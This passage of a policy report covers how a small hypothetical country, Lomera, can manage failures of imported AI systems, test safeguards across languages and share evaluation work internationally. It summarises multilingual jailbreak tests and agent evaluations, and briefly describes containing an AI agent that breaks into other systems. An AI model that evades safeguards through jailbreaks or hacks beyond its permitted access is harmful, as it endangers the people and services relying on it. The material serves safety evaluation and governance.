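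The AI laws in California and New York apply to models based on the computing power used to train them, which is a poor guide to how many hospitals would stop working if a model failed. Lomera could instead require an emergency plan whenever two essential services depend on the same model, or one service has no fallback. This would need only the register and some more phone calls. Cross-border plans are harder, because a developer's "neighbours" may be a hundred countries, and it can't hold talks with each of them. Groups of small countries could ask for one shared plan.

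### Twenty-four hours in Lomera

In this hypothetical failure, the same foreign model runs the hospital's triage system, the payment agent and an agent that schedules the waterworks' pumps. The government's cyber response team has only two engineers.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 02:00 | The developer updates the model, which now ignores the end of any long text. |
| 07:40 | A nurse sees that the triage system has put a man with chest pain nineteenth in the queue. She moves him to the front and rings the duty number on the wall. |
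| 08:10 | An engineer checks the register and finds the two other systems that use the model. |
| 08:40 | She reruns forty old triage cases. Eleven come out wrong, all of them long. |
| 08:50 | The lawyer declares level two. The hospital changes to paper and the payment agent stops. The pump agent stays on, but an operator approves every change. |
| 09:15 | The engineer calls the developer's emergency number and sends her test results to the contacts in neighbouring countries. |
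| 10:00 | The health ministry announces on the radio that waits will be longer and that anyone who is ill should still come. |
| 12:00 | The second engineer goes home to sleep before the night shift. |
| 15:30 | The developer confirms the fault and restores the old version. |
| 18:00 | All forty cases come out right. The hospital stays on paper overnight, when fewer people are there to notice a mistake. |
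| 02:00 | Staff finish contacting every patient whom the system ranked low during the fault. The system will return in the morning, with a nurse checking each ranking. |

Nobody knew the cause at 08:50. If the lawyer had waited for the developer to confirm it, the hospital would have kept using a faulty system for almost seven more hours. The register also saved time, because the same fault looked different in each place. The payment agent was overlooking credit notes at the bottom of invoices, and the pump agent was overlooking the latest water levels. Without the register, three offices might have looked for three separate faults.

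If an AI agent were breaking into other systems, engineers would in the first hour cut its network access and copy the logs before shutting it down, since a restart could erase the evidence. They would have to fix the weakness that let it get out before running it again.

### When switching off does more harm

Shutting down a service can hurt more people than the fault does. Suppose a hospital sees twenty urgent patients a day, and its faulty triage system delays six of them. If nurses who practise with paper forms delay only three, switching to paper prevents three delays a day. But if the nurses are out of practice and delay eight, switching adds two. The hospital should then keep the system on and have a nurse see everyone it ranks low. The hospital can only find out beforehand how many patients its nurses would delay by running an exercise.

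The objection is strongest against shutting down a widely used model everywhere at once, because that also stops the services in which it works properly. Officials can usually take smaller steps. In February 2024, for example, Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people after a fault in that one feature. A deployer can also return to an earlier version, require a person to approve each action, or stop new tasks and let the current ones finish. An order to suspend a service can expire after four hours unless the named authority renews it.

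When an AI agent is attacking other people's systems, its deployer should not be the one who decides whether to shut it down, because a shutdown would harm the deployer's own customers, while the people harmed by waiting are strangers.

Switching off the system also does more harm as staff get out of practice. If Lomera's hospital cancels its exercises because the system is too important to interrupt, the lawyer may have no safe way to stop the system when a real fault occurs.

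## Choosing what to copy, adapt or build locally

When the developer restored the old version of its model, Lomera's hospital got the fix without doing anything. But the paper forms that had kept the hospital running took work to prepare, because a foreign hospital's forms would have listed wards Lomera doesn't have, in a language some of its nurses can't read. A government with few staff should ask what must already exist in the country for each safety measure to work.

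### What each measure depends on

| The measure depends on | Two examples | What to do | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Training it to refuse requests for help with making a poison; correcting a fault that makes it skip the end of long texts | Accept it and spot-check it | Customers of the same model get the change with it |
| Test results that somebody shares | A foreign institute's report on how well a model can hack; a warning that an agent pays twice when the connection drops | Copy, after checking the version | The finding concerns a model or program that is the same everywhere |
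| Local languages and services | A cap on daily payments; a rule for when a nurse overrides the triage system | Copy the idea, set the details locally | The right cap depends on the ministry's invoices, and the rule on how many nurses are on duty |
| Inspectors or courts | A fine for reporting an incident late; a licence for high-risk systems | Wait until somebody can enforce it | A company that expects no inspection and no lawsuit loses little by ignoring the duty |

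A government can sometimes redesign a measure so that it requires less regulatory capacity. Lomera's 72-hour reporting clause, for example, requires only a contract officer who can withhold the supplier's next payment, not an inspectorate.

Lomera gets the changes in the first row free, but a safeguard that reaches every customer can still work better for some than for others. Language is one likely reason.

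### Do safeguards hold outside English?

Developers teach a model to refuse harmful requests largely by rating its answers and adjusting it towards the better ones. *LSR* (2026), a study of West African languages, cites a finding that such training cut harmful answers by about 45 per cent in languages with plenty of digital text, but by only 20 per cent in those with little. The Frontier Model Forum, itself an industry body, says in *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) that safety training rarely takes place in languages other than English.

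Government testing bodies have examined the problem together through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES). Britain's AI Security Institute lists ten members, of which Kenya is the only developing country (UK AISI, 2026).

In February 2025, Singapore led a test of two downloadable models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages (Vij, Chua and colleagues, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, 2026). The participating institutes started with 699 English prompts about privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into ignoring its rules. They translated these into languages such as Kiswahili, Telugu and Farsi, producing more than 6,000 translated prompts, and native speakers checked the translations. Speakers of each language then judged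 whether the models' answers were safe and relevant.

On average, one model answered acceptably 85.1 per cent of the time and the other 73.7 per cent. Every language came within about 10 to 15 per cent of English. But protection against jailbreaks was the weakest, and in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili at least one model handled only about half of those prompts acceptably. In Kiswahili, the two models differed by up to 31 percentage points on the same kind of harm. English was not always the safest language, and on privacy it scored 8 points below the best other language for one model and 14 points below for the other.

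The institutes also had a third model grade the answers. It disagreed with the human graders on 18.9 per cent of the Japanese answers and 15 per cent of the Telugu ones. The most common disagreement was over answers that began with a warning but then gave the harmful information, which the model accepted. A small country can't rely on automatic grading until it has checked the grades against those given by people who speak the language.

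The network's next exercise tested agents. In *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report that two models each attempted 156 tasks in each of nine languages, using simulated tools. Some tasks were open requests for help with fraud. Others were innocent requests that carried a hidden risk, such as posting messages from a file in which one message contained a password. On average, one model passed about 46 per cent of the tasks and the other about 23 per cent. Pass rates were slightly higher in English overall, but only because of one model, and there was no consistent pattern across languages.

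With 156 tasks, chance can shift a pass rate of 46 per cent by about eight points either way, so the exercise could have missed a moderate language gap. The pass rate also mixes safety with competence, because an agent could fail a harmless task if it couldn't use the tools. Still, the best result in any language, about 57 per cent, was well below the results in the earlier exercise, where models only had to answer questions. The comparison is rough because the models and subjects differed, but it suggests that a ministry should worry more about letting a model act than about which language it works in.

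Both exercises used models that are now old. *AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) tested newer ones in ten African languages, including Amharic, Hausa, Swahili and Wolof. An AI model wrote scenarios set in particular countries, and three native speakers from each country checked them. Each scenario was used to create two harmless and two harmful requests. Another model then scored the answers from 0 to 100 for how well they handled risk and how good the language was.

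| Model | Safety, African languages | Safety, English | Language quality, African languages | Language quality, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 96.7 | 98.8 | 86.2 | 99.0 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 82.7 | 87.8 | 69.0 | 93.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 68.5 | 87.5 | 46.8 | 73.5 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 36.0 | 78.0 | 16.4 | 65.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.2 | 76.0 | 8.4 | 74.1 |

The strongest model kept nearly all its English safety score when tested in African languages, while the two smallest in the table lost more than 40 points. OpenAI made both the strongest model and the model that did the scoring, which may have helped the strongest model but can't explain the small models' large drop. The claim that a model's safeguards work wherever it is used is therefore mostly true of the best rented models and false of small downloadable ones. Unfortunately, an office with little money and a poor internet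 connection may well choose a small downloadable model.

Azime and colleagues also found that models often failed to help with a harmful request only because their answer was garbled. A careless tester would count that as a refusal. A later version that writes better Wolof might help with the same request.

For preventing accidents, the language columns matter more than the safety columns. These tests mostly measure whether a model refuses to do harm, but a nurse in Lomera needs it to understand that a patient has chest pain. Even the best model lost 13 points in language quality, and nobody abroad has tested it on her hospital's notes.

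A government can't run safety tests in every language. *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) sorts 58 African languages by how ready they are for safety tests: 15 are fully ready, 10 are mostly ready, and 33, including Wolof and Tigrinya, are still emerging. The ranking considers how much digital text exists in the language, how well models translate into it, how many people speak it, and whether a country where it is spoken has a national AI policy. It shows which languages are easiest to build tests for, but people may need tests most in the languages it ranks lowest.

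The Frontier Model Forum suggests full tests in a few important languages, basic tests in more, and a minimum level of safety for the rest. A hospital could provide that minimum without any testing by having a nurse see every patient who speaks an untested language before the triage system ranks them.

### Do the EU's rules protect people elsewhere?

If the safeguards in the best models also apply abroad, a small country might hope that the European Union's rules will protect it too. The EU's data protection law had this kind of effect, which scholars call the Brussels effect. Companies had to rebuild their systems for storing data and asking for consent, and it then made no economic sense to keep a weaker system for everyone else.

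Schwab and colleagues describe two views on whether EU rules will again spread beyond Europe. Christoph (2026) expects developers to give the full paperwork only to European customers, but adds that the EU may eventually require changes to the most advanced models themselves, and that those changes could spread if the EU specifies them early enough.

Iradukunda (2025) says the EU's code of practice already works at that level, which would make it a global minimum for the companies that sign it.

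Christoph and Iradukunda disagree less than they seem to, because a product has several layers. Refusals that a developer trains into the model will probably reach Lomera, since training a less safe version for a small market would cost money and gain little. Documents will reach Lomera only if somebody asks for them. The layer between these, the filters, monitoring and default settings that run around the model, is the hardest to predict. A developer can switch these on for one country and off for another without retraining the model. Christoph's view fits this layer better than Iradukunda's.

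Lomera could check in an afternoon whether a product behaves differently there than in the EU. Engineers in Lomera and a partner in an EU country would send the product the same 200 prompts, then repeat the test to see how much the answers vary by chance. A clear difference would show that the company treats the markets differently. If the answers match, the EU's rules may not be the reason, because the developer might have built the same safeguards anyway.

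Whatever the result, the treasury should ask for the documents that the supplier gives its European customers. The supplier has already written them, so it can't reasonably refuse because of the cost. But the treasury can't tell from them whether the triage system works in Lomera.

### What checking costs a poor country

Dias, in *Closing the AI Assurance Divide*, a 2026 policy brief for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, examines why so little of this local checking happens. "Assurance" here means assessing whether an AI system deserves trust and telling others the result. Dias interviewed 20 practitioners in Asia, Latin America and Africa, and compared the public money available:

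| Country or bloc | Funds for AI safety work, millions of US dollars |
|---|---|
| United States | 82 |
| United Kingdom | 65 |
| European Union | 51 |
| Canada | 36.5 |
| Brazil | 7 |
| India | 2 |

The first four figures are for safety institutes in 2025, and the last two are initial allocations for trust and safety, so the comparison isn't exact. But India has about 20 times as many people as Britain.

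Many of the practitioners named a shortage of computing power as a major obstacle. Dias gives the example of a well-known Stanford evaluation of 30 models, which cost $38,001 in fees for access to closed models and used an estimated 19,500 hours on specialised chips for the open ones. A university in Lomera would struggle to match that, but Lomera doesn't need to rank the world's models. It can test the triage system with 400 written cases, using free software such as Britain's Inspect or Singapore's Moonshot. That test would be over 40,000 times smaller than the Stanford evaluation, which sent more than 17 million queries.

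It is harder to reduce the time needed from people who know the country. A standard American test for bias covers race, religion and disability but not caste, so it is inadequate for India. Before their first experiment, the evaluators who adapted it had to check every question by hand, add and remove some, translate the test into seven Indian languages, have people correct the translations, and devise new measures.

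Two of Dias's obstacles are legal and political. In Kenya, a research organisation that wanted to test AI safety had to use costly technical methods to comply with data protection law, although removing names from the data might have protected people just as well for far less money. When the EU imposed obligations on foreign AI companies, it faced threats of tariffs. A country that depends on foreign aid could hardly withstand such pressure. This is another reason for Lomera to start with conditions on its own purchases, which are harder to portray as an attack on another country's industry.

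Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026), in *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, argue that the root of the problem is a lack of funding rather than capacity. They counted fewer than 20 published independent audits and assessments in ten years of AI systems in use across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, and South and Southeast Asia. In Latin America alone, researchers have documented 234 public-sector algorithms. Galdon Clavell and Magaard expect skilled people to appear once somebody requires evaluations and pays for them. Brazil's national AI plan allocates less than 0.5% of its budget of about $4.25 billion to oversight.

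Their own work at Eticas supports part of this. The organisation carried out 13 short assessments in Africa, Asia and the Pacific on modest budgets and found something to fix every time. Such fixes cost little early in a system's development. In a Ugandan project that estimates coffee yields from photographs, for example, Eticas advised removing farmers' personal details before anyone published the data.

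Eticas sells audits, so it would benefit if funders made them compulsory. Funding also doesn't produce experienced testers within a year, and Dias reports that many of those who are trained leave for better pay abroad. Galdon Clavell and Magaard are probably right that a small budget is enough for a short assessment of one system, but even rich countries don't have enough people to test the most capable models.

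### Present harms and future ones

Galdon Clavell and Magaard also argue that AI safety institutes focus on the wrong risks. The institutes study what the most advanced models might do, such as helping to make biological weapons, but have no mandate to examine systems that already decide who gets welfare or medical care. Other bodies examine some of those systems in rich countries, but nobody does in most poorer countries.

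One of their audits examined a model that a Latin American government used to score 3.9 million children for risk. The model's ranking accuracy was 0.94 on a common measure where 1 is perfect, but at the setting that triggered alerts, it missed about one in four of the children whom the authorities separated from their families. It also scored 16- and 17-year-olds every month, though its training data had contained none. The government received the audit in March 2020, and nobody has published it. The model was an ordinary statistical one rather than advanced AI, but Lomera's triage system could fail in the same way, and no foreign test of the underlying model would reveal it.

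The criticism is fair about the institutes' mandates but not about all of their work. Kenya wrote ten of the fraud tasks for the network's agent exercise, covering phishing and impersonation, which already harm people. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* also lists Kenya among the members that analysed how agents behaved in the hacking tests. Kenya's institute therefore worked on both an everyday harm and an advanced capability in the same project.

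A single institution makes sense for a poor country because both jobs need much the same people and equipment. Someone who can write realistic test cases in Kiswahili, run them and judge the answers can test whether a model will commit fraud one month and test a hospital's chatbot the next. Two institutions would compete for the same few candidates. One limitation of the network's exercises is that they tested agents only with simulated tools, never at work in a real office.

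An institute that handles both advanced models and local systems may neglect the local ones, because foreign partners invite it to work on advanced models and that work brings prestige. The Frontier Model Forum calls safety institutes natural partners for native-language tests of weapons and hacking risks, and these tests would also save its member companies some effort. An institute can reasonably agree to run them if the companies pay. Its founding document should reserve a fixed share of staff time, perhaps two-thirds in a country like Lomera, for systems that local people already depend on.

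### How copying fails

In 2000, the political scientists David Dolowitz and David Marsh described three ways a borrowed policy can fail. The borrower may know too little about how the policy works in its original country, may leave out a part that made it work there, or may ignore differences between the two countries. One of their examples is Britain's Child Support Agency, which opened in 1993 and drew on American practice to make absent parents pay for their children. By 2006, when ministers announced they would scrap it, parents owed more than £3 billion.

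A country that copies the EU's AI Act could easily leave out the standards bodies, accredited assessors, market inspectors and courts that the Act relies on, most of which the EU already had. Dias reports that certification bodies in many developing countries lack the money and staff to take on AI. If one of these countries copied the licence for high-risk systems, honest suppliers would have nobody to apply to, and dishonest suppliers would carry on as before.

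Lant Pritchett, Michael Woolcock and Matt Andrews, who study why states fail to deliver services, use the term "isomorphic mimicry" for when an agency adopts the laws, titles and organisation charts of a successful foreign regulator without becoming able to do its work. The term comes from harmless snakes that have evolved the colours of venomous ones. Donors and foreign governments encourage this mimicry because they can check an organisation chart more easily than they can check whether inspections take place. Uganda once received nearly full marks for its anti-corruption laws on an international index that also showed a huge gap between those laws and what officials did.

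The same researchers warn against giving a new agency too much to do too soon. An agency that has to license every AI system in its first year will approve applications without reading them, and its staff will come to think that is their job.

Rich places also adopt rules that are hard to enforce. New York City requires employers that use hiring algorithms to have them audited for bias every year and publish the results. Galdon Clavell and Magaard note that fewer than 5 per cent of the employers covered have published an audit. Since employers largely decide for themselves whether the law applies to their software, an outsider can't tell how many of the others are breaking it.

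The survey by Schwab and colleagues contains a possible warning. Sixteen of their 20 jurisdictions have provisions in at least three of the four areas they studied, but only five have more than a single provision in every area. A thin law isn't necessarily mimicry, since governments often pass a framework first and fill it in later. Even an empty law can be useful, because it gives a court or a journalist something to hold the government to. This is a reasonable defence for a year or two. After that, the following signs suggest that the agency is only for show:

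- The law names a regulator, but the budget has no line for its salaries.
- Companies must report incidents, and nobody at the regulator can say which telephone number they should ring.
- The text refers to "accredited bodies" or "harmonised standards" that don't exist in the country.
- The annual report counts forms received and workshops held, but no system that the agency changed, delayed or stopped.
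- Staff have visited more foreign conferences than local hospitals.
- Nobody can describe an accident that the rule would have prevented.

The last sign is the most useful because officials can check it before they copy anything. Pritchett and his colleagues recommend starting from a local problem, trying something small, and changing it if it doesn't work. In Lomera the problem might be that a tired nurse can't tell when the triage system is wrong. A government that starts from a problem like this may still borrow a foreign rule, but it will know which problem the rule is meant to solve.

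### Ten people in Lomera

Suppose a donor pays for three more posts, which brings Lomera's team from seven people to ten. The government keeps the seven in their current jobs rather than moving them to a new AI safety agency, because the treasury officers' power over contracts and the bank supervisors' power over licences come with those jobs. The team meets every Monday. Two of the new staff, a nurse and a tester who speaks both of the country's main languages, join the digital ministry. The third, an investigator, works at the university that receives incident reports, away from the officials who can punish people.

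| Measure | Copy, adapt or build | Staff | Work in the first year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract conditions | Copy clauses, adapt the amounts | 2 treasury contract officers | Renegotiate the three dangerous systems' contracts, and obtain the EU documents and foreign test reports |
| Weekly tests and hazard analysis | Copy free software, build the test cases | 2 engineers | Rerun old cases every week and after each model update; examine one possible loss at the hospital |
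| Language tests | Adapt | 1 tester | Test the triage system in both languages and in notes that mix them |
| Fallbacks and exercises | Build | 1 nurse | Write the paper forms and run two exercises at the hospital and one at the waterworks |
| AI in banks | Adapt | 2 bank supervisors | Add ten questions on AI to inspections that already take place |
| Legal orders and emergencies | Adapt | 1 lawyer | Keep the treasury's circular up to date and take charge when two services fail |
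| Incidents and near misses | Adapt | 1 investigator | Find the cause of each new kind of fault and warn other offices |

The language test shows how much work one row involves. The nurse writes 200 short cases, and the tester prepares each in both languages and in the mixture nurses use, which makes 600. Three native speakers judge each answer, each spending about four minutes on it. That takes about 120 hours in total, so six part-time helpers can finish in a week at 20 hours each. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is a free guide to choosing and setting up the automatic part.

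Even if the system ranks all 200 cases in one language correctly, the test rules out only error rates above about 1.5 per cent, and only if the cases resemble real patients. The nurse's paper forms are therefore as important as the test.

Ten people can't do everything, and the team should publish what it leaves undone so that nobody assumes otherwise:

- It doesn't test whether models can help with weapons or hacking, and relies on what foreign institutes publish.
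- It doesn't inspect developers.
- The 11 less dangerous public systems on its register get one telephone call a year.
- Schools, shops and private employers get no supervision beyond the ordinary law.
- Nobody looks for downloaded models on private computers.
- The country's smaller languages go untested, so the hospital has a nurse see those patients first.

The donor's money will probably run out after three years. The treasury should decide now which of the three posts it would then fund. The nurse's post should come first, because the hospital can't safely switch off its triage system without her exercises.

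## Sharing the work between countries

Lomera's team of ten can't test whether a model can help with weapons or hacking, so they rely on what foreign institutes publish. This reliance is safe only if the institutes test well and their findings reach a country with no laboratory and little influence. Few countries can check airliners, vaccines or nuclear reactors alone either, and governments have spent decades working out how to share that work.

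### Auditing the regulators

When a foreign airliner lands in Lomera, the country's officials rely on inspections done elsewhere. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency with 193 member states, therefore audits national regulators rather than airlines. Since 1999 its teams have asked each country several hundred questions, such as whether it has enough qualified inspectors and whether they make airlines fix the faults they find. A country's score is the share of its answers that are satisfactory, and the world average is a little under 70 per cent. ICAO publishes the scores, and issues a public warning when a country licenses airlines that don't meet minimum standards and fails to correct the problem.

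ICAO can't fine a country or ground its aircraft, so the pressure to meet its standards comes from other governments. The United States itself assesses whether other countries meet those standards, and airlines from a country that fails can't add flights to the United States. The European Union bans some airlines outright.

In June 2015, after an audit, ICAO issued a public warning about Thailand, whose officials had licensed airlines without checking them properly. Japan, South Korea and China had already restricted new Thai flights, and the United States lowered Thailand's safety rating in December. Thailand set up a new regulator, hired British advisers and began certifying its airlines again. ICAO withdrew the warning in October 2017, but the United States didn't restore the rating until April 2025. The audit made a middle-income country rebuild its regulator, but its airlines lost routes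 for years.

Poorer countries have gained less from aviation audits. Africa's average audit score is still well below the world's, probably because audits identify shortages of inspectors but don't provide the money to hire more. Some small countries pool their inspectors. Six Eastern Caribbean states share one aviation authority, which costs each of them much less than running its own. However, when the United States lowered the authority's rating in 2020, the downgrade applied to all six states.

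AI has no agreed list of standards to audit regulators against, whereas the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) has more than 12,000 standards and recommended practices. Auditors could still ask who can switch off each dangerous AI system and when someone last tried to. A reasonable first audit would cover Karsia's 30 systems and Lomera's three.

### Borrowing another regulator's work

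The World Health Organization (WHO) grades national medicines regulators from one to four. Roughly 70 per cent of countries are at the two lowest levels. Tanzania was the first African country to reach level three, in 2018, and by late 2025 at least eight others had followed. WHO also lists about 40 regulators, most of them European, whose work it considers good enough for everyone else to use.

These grades make reliance safer. Reliance means that one regulator uses another's assessment in its own decision and remains responsible for that decision. For example, if WHO has already assessed a malaria drug, it can send its confidential report to a national regulator, with the maker's consent. The national regulator, which can still reject the drug, promises to keep the report secret and aims to decide within 90 days.

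Countries can also rely on their neighbours. In 2013 Zambia, Zimbabwe, Botswana and Namibia began to review medicines together. One or two of them assess an application, experts from the rest discuss the assessment, and then each government decides for itself. Other countries in southern Africa have since joined.

Relying on outside assessments has brought poorer countries medicines that they couldn't have assessed themselves. Donors used WHO's approvals to decide which cheap HIV drugs were safe to buy, and during the pandemic many governments used its assessments to authorise vaccines within weeks. Much of the money for WHO's assessments comes from donors and manufacturers' fees, so this work could end if a few governments withdrew their support. Countries also have to check the medicines that arrive. The Gambia had no laboratory able to test medicines in 2022, when investigators linked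 cough syrups from India to the deaths of at least 66 children.

Under mutual recognition, countries agree to accept each other's tests or certificates as equal to their own. About 30 countries do this for the security of IT products through an arrangement called Common Criteria, in which some members issue certificates and others only accept them. Since 2014, the duty to accept certificates has covered only the less demanding kinds of evaluation, because members didn't trust one another enough to include the rest.

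It is too early for mutual recognition of AI tests. In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) cite the British AI institute's own view that evaluations can't yet certify a system as safe. Small changes in a test's wording can alter the result a lot. Lomera should therefore use foreign tests but never promise to accept them.

### Answering questions from other governments

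After Chernobyl, governments wanted a say in how their neighbours ran reactors, but few would have accepted a foreign inspector with the power to close one. The Convention on Nuclear Safety, in force since 1996, has more than 90 members and relies on peer review, with no penalties. Every three years, each member writes a report on its own nuclear safety. The other members read it, send written questions and discuss the answers at a meeting in Vienna.

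Governments can also invite the International Atomic Energy Agency to send a team of foreign specialists to review a plant or a regulator. Kenya and Ghana have both invited a team before building a nuclear power plant. Those teams reviewed 19 kinds of preparation, from trained staff to emergency plans. A visit gives a country with little experience two weeks with people who have done the job elsewhere, and it takes less staff time than writing a national report. In several rounds of reporting, some members, mostly countries without reactors, didn't submit a report.

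A government can also ignore the advice. In 2007 a visiting team told Japan to clarify how two of its nuclear safety bodies divided their responsibilities. Japan replaced both bodies in 2012, a year after the Fukushima disaster.

Offering governments money and membership has influenced them more than questioning them about safety. Bulgaria, Lithuania and Slovakia agreed to close eight old Soviet-designed reactors because the European Union made closure a condition of joining. The EU set aside about 3.8 billion euros for the period up to 2020 to help them.

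For AI, peer review would mostly concern the few governments that host leading developers. Lomera's lawyer could ask these governments in writing how they would learn of a dangerous fault and whom they would tell, so that even an evasive answer would be on record.

### Selling only from a certified country

Robert Trager and colleagues proposed a tougher system in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). A new international organisation would audit countries, much as ICAO does, and certify those that properly supervise the AI developers on their territory. Members would refuse to import products containing AI from uncertified countries, and could also stop selling those countries the chips needed to train large models.

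Under the proposal, a developer would lose customers if its government didn't supervise it, so it would have a reason to want good supervision at home. International inspectors would examine governments rather than companies, which would keep most trade secrets in the developer's own country. According to Scholefield and colleagues, the proposal would cover models trained with more than 10²⁴ calculations.

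No international organisation lists countries with weak controls on AI, but banking shows what such a list could cost them. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, publishes a "grey list" of countries with weak controls. In a 2021 paper for the International Monetary Fund, Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated that listing a country cuts the capital flowing into it by 7.6 per cent of GDP on average. South Africa spent more than two and a half years on the list, tightened its controls and came off in October 2025. Listing can push a country to improve its controls, but a poor country can lose a lot of capital while its officials do that work.

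For AI, the pressure would also be hard to apply to the countries where it matters most. If the United States failed its certification, few governments could do without American models, whereas all of them could easily exclude Lomera. The organisation should therefore exempt countries that have neither a leading developer nor large data centres. Without this exemption, Lomera would have to build an inspectorate even though it has no companies to supervise.

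### What forty countries would save

All the figures in this example are invented. Forty countries want to use the same new model. If each spends 60 person-weeks on testing it, they spend 2,400 between them. If one institute does the full test for everyone and each country adds four person-weeks of tests on its own languages and services, the total is

60 + (40 × 4) = 220.

Sharing the testing saves the forty countries 2,180 of 2,400 person-weeks, or 91 per cent. Most of them don't have the 60 person-weeks each would need to test on its own, so without sharing they would probably test nothing.

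But a mistake by the institute then affects every country. Suppose a full test has a 10 per cent chance of missing a serious fault. If forty countries run independent tests, about four will miss the fault and the others can warn them. If they all rely on one test, there is a 10 per cent chance that all forty miss it.

The local tests can recover much of this loss, even if they are short. If each has a 5 per cent chance of finding a fault that the shared test missed, the chance that all forty miss it is 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13 per cent. Reporting local findings to everyone would then cut the risk from 10 per cent to 1.3 per cent. A second institute could also repeat the full test. The table assumes that it would miss half of what the first missed, since the two would probably use similar methods.

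| Arrangement | Person-weeks | Chance that a country uses the model without knowing of the fault |
|---|---|---|
| One shared test; countries keep their local results to themselves | 220 | 9.5% |
| One shared test; countries report local results to everyone | 220 | 1.3% |
| Two shared tests; countries report local results to everyone | 280 | 0.6% |

Reporting local results makes by far the biggest difference and requires almost no extra resources. The benefit shrinks if all forty countries use the same local test, because they will tend to miss the same problems. A group should agree on a common report format and let each country write its own test cases.

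Aviation has had a shared error of this kind. Regulators around the world had accepted the American approval of the Boeing 737 MAX, including its flawed software. After the second crash, in March 2019, the FAA said it saw no reason to ground the aircraft. China grounded it the day after the crash and the European Union a day later, both before the United States did. They had relied on the FAA's work but were still free to disagree with it. Lomera's hospital needs the same freedom to stop using a model that a foreign institute has approved.

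### What governments agreed in autumn 2026

On 21 September 2026, leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission signed a joint statement, which the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives in full. The signatories included Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Türkiye, Kenya and South Africa. They called for three things:

- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and enough access for qualified independent evaluators.
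- Governments should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that countries in all regions have access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
- UN members should explore creating an institution that can set standards, enable verification and bring states together when a model crosses a capability threshold.

The statement stayed open for others to sign. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries a day later, and by late October there were 22. The original list did not include the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan or India.

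Norway and Finland called a follow-up video meeting on 28 October, where Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed an international pilot scheme for reporting AI incidents, modelled on aviation. AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026) describes the plan. Interested countries would agree on categories of incident and on what to record, then work out how to exchange reports securely. After testing what works, they would consider a larger scheme. Wong also wanted small groups of countries from different regions to lead particular tasks.

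His main reason was that most knowledge about the safety of advanced models comes from their developers, while governments and businesses run into failures that existing rules don't require anyone to report. Lomera could share one such failure, in which the payment agent pays twice when the connection drops. According to EconoTimes' *Wong Proposes Voluntary Pilot to Share Cross-Border AI Incident Reports* (2026), joining would be voluntary and the exchange would respect security and commercial secrets. Finland and Norway announced further talks among experts, but gave no timetable and did not say that the pilot would go ahead.

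The Paris declaration of 9 November, made at a meeting hosted by President Macron, also included companies. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), published that day, lists six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), ten companies and four civil society organisations. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published the next day, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. It lists nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, but not Sakana AI, a Japanese company on the first list.

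The signatories made commitments in three areas:

- **Testing.** They will build a common framework for evaluating advanced models and managing their risks. They will publish the "non-sensitive findings" of their evaluations in a standard format and set up a shared public repository.
- **Responsibility.** Developers will disclose what their models can do, their limitations and their known risks. They will build ways to shut down models under their control, including during training and internal use. Governments recognise that the law has to make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage, including damage across borders.
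- **Warnings.** Governments, companies and researchers will share information on serious incidents and on early signs of harm. Governments will offer whistleblowers confidential channels.

The shutdown promise is the most useful because it covers training and internal use, where most of the known agent incidents of 2026 began. The promise on outside evaluation is weaker. Developers will support such evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with their existing arrangements, so a company could keep the promise without changing anything. The signatories agreed only to explore whether a new cooperation mechanism would help with warnings.

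Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports that the declaration sets no shared limits on risk and that the French safety organisation CeSIA thinks it lacks enforcement power. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions, but the United States didn't sign. Google, Meta and China didn't join either.

The table compares the two declarations with the membership of the International Network, the main group of public AI testing bodies.

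| Country | Call for Control, launch list | Paris declaration, by 10 November | International Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| United States | No | No | Yes |
| China | No | No | No |
| United Kingdom, France, Japan | No | Yes | Yes |
| Kenya, Singapore, Australia | Yes | No | Yes |
| Norway, Finland, Netherlands, Bahrain | Yes | Yes | No |
| South Africa, Germany | Yes | No | No, though the European Commission is a member |
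| Sierra Leone | No | Yes | No |

Canada is the only country in all three groups. The groups still share enough members for one to pass its work to another, provided someone has the job of doing so.

Britain wants to take international AI standards to the G20 in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026). Norway will make the safety of advanced AI its priority when it chairs Nordic and Baltic cooperation on digital policy that year, as Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026) reports. In the *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (Cabinet Office, 2026), signed on 12 November, ministers from the two countries commit to explore closer cooperation between their AI institutes, including sharing good practice in testing and knowledge about the risks of advanced systems. The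 statement creates no legal obligations.

### What the International Network does

Governments launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

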